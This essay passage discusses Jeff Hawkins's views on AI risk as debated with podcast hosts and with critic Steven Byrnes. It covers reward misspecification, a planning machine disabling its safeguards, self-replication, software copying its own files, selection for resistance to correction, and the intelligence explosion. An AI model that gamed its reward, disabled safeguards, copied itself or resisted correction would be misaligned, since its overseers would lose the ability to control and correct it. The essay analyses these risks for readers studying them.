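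Many neuroscientists reject the picture of a new, clever brain on top of an old, animal one. The notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk episode link to a paper on this, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and the human neocortex relies on older structures for thinking. Byrnes therefore divides the brain differently from Hawkins, into parts that learn from scratch and parts that steer them. He counts the amygdala, which Hawkins wants to leave out, among the parts that learn. This corrects the anatomy but keeps Hawkins's idea of separating goals from learning.

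Byrnes's main objection is about what engineers would put in the old brain's place. In the book, Hawkins imagines the old brain saying it is hungry. The neocortex calmly suggests two places to find food, and the old brain vetoes the one that requires crossing a field where tigers live. Byrnes treats this as a design for a machine, in which an artificial cortex proposes plans and a second component, which he calls the judge, approves or rejects them. Hawkins agrees that a machine needs something like this. His example is construction robots sent to Mars, which would have to work instead of lying in the sun.

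The judge is hard to write. If it understands what a Mars habitat is, it is an intelligent system and needs goals of its own, which is the problem the engineers started with. If it is a simple program, it has to judge plans it doesn't understand. A robot building an oxygen machine might need a gear, and the gear might need a lubricant, so the judge has to learn to approve a search for lubricant without knowing what lubricant is.

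Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. First, the rule in the judge may be a poor substitute for what people want. A machine running a company and rewarded only for a higher share price might find that hacking the stock exchange works better than good management. Second, the judge's learned approvals may come to differ from the rule, so that the machine pursues things the rule was never meant to reward.

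Hawkins's own book gives an example of a motivation system losing control, in a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins is in favour of people doing this. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins hopes to thwart the drives evolution gave him but doesn't expect an artificial cortex to do the same to the drives its engineers give it.

The comparison with automatic brakes has the same problem. A car doesn't look for ways to disable its brakes, but a machine that plans might try to disable a safeguard that gets in the way of its task. Byrnes still favours safeguards, but he thinks they will hold against a highly intelligent machine only if they are unbreakable or the machine wants to keep them, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it does.

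One possible solution is to build only the map, with no judge, and ask it questions. Byrnes once found this idea attractive but is now less keen on it. He thinks a system that only predicts could answer questions whose answers come to mind at once. On harder problems, people decide which idea to try next and when to give up on one, and he thinks they need something like reward to make those decisions.

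Hawkins's theory has a similar problem, because it says cortical columns learn by moving. He told Rutt that, as far as anyone knows, every column in the neocortex has a motor output. A map only records what a surveyor finds, but an artificial cortex would also have to choose where to look next, perhaps by estimating how much each move would teach it. Unlike a map, a machine that chooses its own movements in order to learn already has a goal, though that goal is far from hunger or ambition and may be harmless if the system only ever plans one move ahead.

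## Which dangers did he accept, and what future did he hope for?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins called AI a dangerous technology and said he was "totally worried about it." He expected people to use it badly, sometimes without understanding the consequences. He denied that an AI system would create an existential risk on its own, and said this was the only point on which he disagreed with other people.

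Fridman suggested that people are very good at surviving and would be hard to wipe out. Hawkins agreed but went further, saying that AI systems would never try to do so.

### Misuse and human nature

In his interview with Kawasaki, Hawkins compared intelligent machines to computers. People can put a computer into a self-guided missile, which is dangerous, but they still build computers. He expected this century to go much like the last one, when computers disrupted many things without threatening humanity's existence.

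Kawasaki found it ironic that the big threats at the time, a virus and climate change, didn't need any particular intelligence. Hawkins replied that the true threat to humanity's long-term survival is its own intelligence. He said it produced nuclear weapons and led indirectly to climate change, because people became so good at extracting energy and multiplying. He added that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could let people create very harmful viruses.

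This is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman, that the intelligence side of the equation is "not risky at all." His theory suggests an explanation: human intelligence is dangerous because of the drives it serves. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, *A Thousand Brains* describes the neocortex as giving the old brain's impulses weapons and tools they would otherwise lack. But an intelligent machine would do the same for its owner, supplying the ability to act on the owner's motives.

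Hawkins told Fridman that a lot of people could create a virus capable of wiping out humanity, and that terrorists wouldn't need much money to do it. If an intelligent machine helped them design it, people could go extinct even though the machine had no goals of its own. Hawkins would call this misuse, because he separates misuse from existential risk by who starts the disaster, not by how many people it kills. His denial of existential risk from AI is therefore narrower than it first sounds.

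Fridman also asked what worried him most about human nature. Hawkins said that people find it hard to separate their reason from their evolutionary heritage, and that they easily form false beliefs about anything they can't check for themselves. He told Kawasaki that every child should learn how the brain forms beliefs, just as they learn about DNA, so that they would be more willing to suspect they were wrong. Such teaching might make people less polarised over a generation or two, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist with a virus.

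### Harm without a bad actor

Fridman's example of Twitter's recommendation algorithm was a harder case because it didn't involve anyone with bad intentions. Fridman asked whether an artificial neocortex that spread as fast as TikTok could destroy the world.

Hawkins counted computer viruses among the unpredictable uses of computers. He thought people had accepted the dangers of computers because the benefits were so great, and that they should accept the dangers of intelligent machines for the same reason. He also expected the machines to help people understand and reduce risks, including climate change.

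That is plausible for climate change, which scientists already measure. A recommendation system is different because its harm may become visible only after everyone is using it, when the company already depends on the income. Watching for bad actors wouldn't help either, since the system is doing what its engineers wanted.

### Why he feared self-replication

When Fridman described automated factories that make robots, Hawkins told him he had "hit on the right thing." Hawkins saw self-replication as the danger to worry about. A virus has no intelligence, but it can spread through a population because each copy makes more copies. Anything that doubles daily grows from one copy to more than a billion in 30 days.

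Replication also matters to Hawkins because nothing evolves without it. He said people blame intelligence for the damage humans have done to other species, but humans also replicate and now number in the billions. An intelligent machine that can't reproduce has no descendants in which a desire to survive could evolve.

Fridman accepted that superintelligence and self-replication don't have to go together. But he thought companies would combine them for profit, and would be more tempted to let the systems build more of themselves as the systems became more intelligent. He couldn't see a similar way to make a lot of money by releasing viruses.

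Hawkins answered that society has to regulate things that make money for someone but could do great harm. He wanted people to watch constantly for bad actors, and he said, "don't ever, ever create a self-replicating system." He didn't say who would write or enforce such a rule. It would be hard to enforce in the case Fridman raised, where a company automates its mines, then its parts supply and then its assembly lines, and each step is profitable and seems harmless.

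A factory that builds new factories would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and run the whole supply chain, and Hawkins said that nobody would manage this in the next hundred years. When Fridman brought up Tesla's aim of turning raw materials into finished cars in one factory, Hawkins said that many industries had long had that goal, but that it wasn't what he meant. He said true self-replication involves only the thing that replicates, so a process with people in it doesn't count, "unless somehow we're duped into it."

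This definition is too strict for his own example. A biological virus can't copy itself alone. It uses the machinery of the cells it enters, which is why something so small can spread so fast. A machine wouldn't need its own mine either if it could use existing factories, and it could pay or persuade people to do the rest. Hawkins's remark about people being duped allows for this, but neither man followed it up.

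### Can software copy itself?

Hawkins told Fridman that self-replication is dangerous in the virtual world as well as the physical one, and he mentioned computer viruses, which already copy themselves. Software can spread without building anything, so his estimate of a hundred years applies only to machines that have to manufacture their own bodies. An AI model is a set of files, and a program with access to enough computers could copy those files and run them.

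As Hawkins pointed out, a computer can't add a register to itself, but this limits software less than it seems to. A computer with 16 registers can imitate one with 32 by running a program that keeps the other 16 values in ordinary memory. The imitation is slower, but it can do the same calculations.

An AI system that only made identical copies of itself wouldn't evolve, because selection requires variation. The more relevant case is an AI system that helps build a different and better one. By late 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. By Hawkins's definition this isn't self-replication, because people still choose the goals and decide which models to train and release.

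The process still has the parts of evolution that worried him. Each new model differs from the last, and companies keep the ones that perform well. If a tendency to resist correction improved performance, the companies might keep that too without noticing. Human involvement is a safeguard only while the people involved understand what they are selecting. Hawkins accepts something similar about ideas. According to Shortform, he warns in the book about self-propagating false beliefs, though these can't spread without people.

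His position also varied in strength. He told Fridman that nobody must ever build an intelligent machine that can replicate itself. According to an account on Siemens's company blog, he made the more reassuring claim that intelligent machines won't be able to replicate themselves.

### The intelligence explosion

Harris's point that machines would think many times faster than people leads to a further worry, the intelligence explosion. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how it would work. An AI system becomes better than people at AI research and uses this ability to improve AI. The improved system is even better at the research, and the cycle repeats until one system exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability.

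Hawkins answers this in *A Thousand Brains*, not in an interview. According to Shortform's summary, he argues that a machine can't acquire knowledge just by thinking. It has to do experiments and gather data, which take as long as the physical work requires.

If developing a better AI system takes ten months, two spent thinking and eight waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks instantly would still need eight months. If every later generation also needs eight months of experiments, progress would be a little faster than before, but it would not accelerate into an intelligence explosion.

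The result changes if each generation also makes the experiments faster. If the first generation takes eight months, the second four and the third two, the total never exceeds 16 months, however many generations there are. In practice, the supply of chips and electricity would eventually stop the halving, though possibly only after the machines had become far more capable than people.

So Hawkins's answer is strongest where nobody can speed up the experiment, as in a five-year study of a drug's effects on people. It is weaker for AI research, where the experiments mostly run on computers and a better researcher may need fewer of them. In his book, Hawkins also expects one AI system's learning to be easy to transfer to others. If so, thousands of machines could run different experiments at the same time and share the results.

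### Machines as heirs to human knowledge

Hawkins hopes for much more from intelligent machines than better cars and household robots. He told Fridman that for him the point of life is to acquire knowledge and understand more about the universe. Human bodies are poorly suited to life beyond Earth, and Earth won't be habitable forever. He thought intelligent machines could travel through the galaxy in people's place, carrying human knowledge and history. He compared them to his children, who will outlive him and have their own knowledge as well as some of his.

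The last part of his book is about this. He thought it was the best part, but he told Rutt that he had been advised to leave it out as off topic, and that some readers who loved the rest had called it stupid.

He compared humanity with the dinosaurs, who raised their young and struggled to survive for tens of millions of years. If people hadn't found their bones, nobody would know they had existed. To keep humanity from being forgotten, he proposed putting a few satellites into orbit around the sun and sending them a copy of Wikipedia every day. If civilisation collapsed, a later intelligent species on Earth could find the satellites.

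He also wanted to leave a sign for anyone outside the solar system. Astronomers detect distant planets by the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. An object orbiting the sun could block the sun's light in a pattern that no planet would produce, such as the digits of pi. It would need no power or operator.

He wants such a long-lasting signal because technological civilisations may not last long. If a civilisation transmits radio signals for 10,000 years at some random point in a galaxy's ten-billion-year history, the chance that it is transmitting at any given moment is one in a million. A signal that lasted a billion years would raise the chance to one in ten.

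Fridman asked about two other ways for people to outlast their biology. Hawkins thought uploading a mind to a computer might take a thousand years, because it would mean replicating the body as well as the brain. He also thought people wouldn't like the result. The computer would feel that it was the person, he said, but the original would still be there and wouldn't want to be thrown away. He was also unenthusiastic about merging brains with machines through implants. That would require knowing what kind of cell each of billions of signals came from, and the person would still die. Fridman thought machine learning could probably interpret the signals, and that getting clean ones out of the brain was the harder problem.

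### Would the heirs be safe by his own rules?

The plan to send machines to the stars conflicts with Hawkins's rule against self-replication. Machines wear out, so if they are to preserve knowledge after people are gone, they will have to repair themselves and eventually build their own replacements. Hawkins described these machines to Fridman about 12 minutes after warning him never to create a self-replicating system, and Fridman didn't ask how both could be right.

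The machine heirs would also need goals, which a map of the world doesn't provide. Shortform's account of the book concludes that they would need the curiosity and drive to explore the galaxy. Engineers could supply these goals, as Hawkins says they must for any useful machine. But if the machines then replicated with small changes over millions of years, his own account of evolution suggests that those with the strongest drive to survive would become more common.

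Hawkins's episode in the "worthy successor" series on The Trajectory is titled *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. Preserving knowledge is a much more modest job than succeeding humanity, because a successor would also have to decide what to do with that knowledge.

### What would count as a catastrophe?

Hawkins told Rutt that humanity could try to preserve its biology, its knowledge or both, though the two goals conflict. He said he cares about humanity's knowledge and its ability to understand the world, not the genetic makeup of human bodies. Rutt said his listeners were used to discussions of AI risk and moved on to the old brain without asking what Hawkins would give up for the sake of knowledge.

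Fridman asked whether Hawkins would be okay with the human species vanishing if intelligent systems preserved its knowledge and kept expanding it. Hawkins said he didn't want humans to die. But if he and Fridman were the last two people on Earth and had to admit that "we blew it", he would feel better knowing that the knowledge had survived and that machines carrying it had left Earth.

This is a reasonable preference, and many people who want humanity to survive would share it, but it affects how bad he thinks extinction would be. Someone who values only human lives would see little difference between extinction with and without an archive, while for Hawkins the archive saves much of what matters. By the same reasoning, a disaster that left a few million people alive but destroyed all human knowledge would seem worse to him than to someone who counts only survivors.

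Hawkins thinks AI won't cause human extinction because machines have no goals of their own, a reason separate from his views on extinction itself. In his example, people destroy themselves and the machines inherit their knowledge. Fridman didn't ask whether he would feel the same comfort if the machines had caused the extinction.
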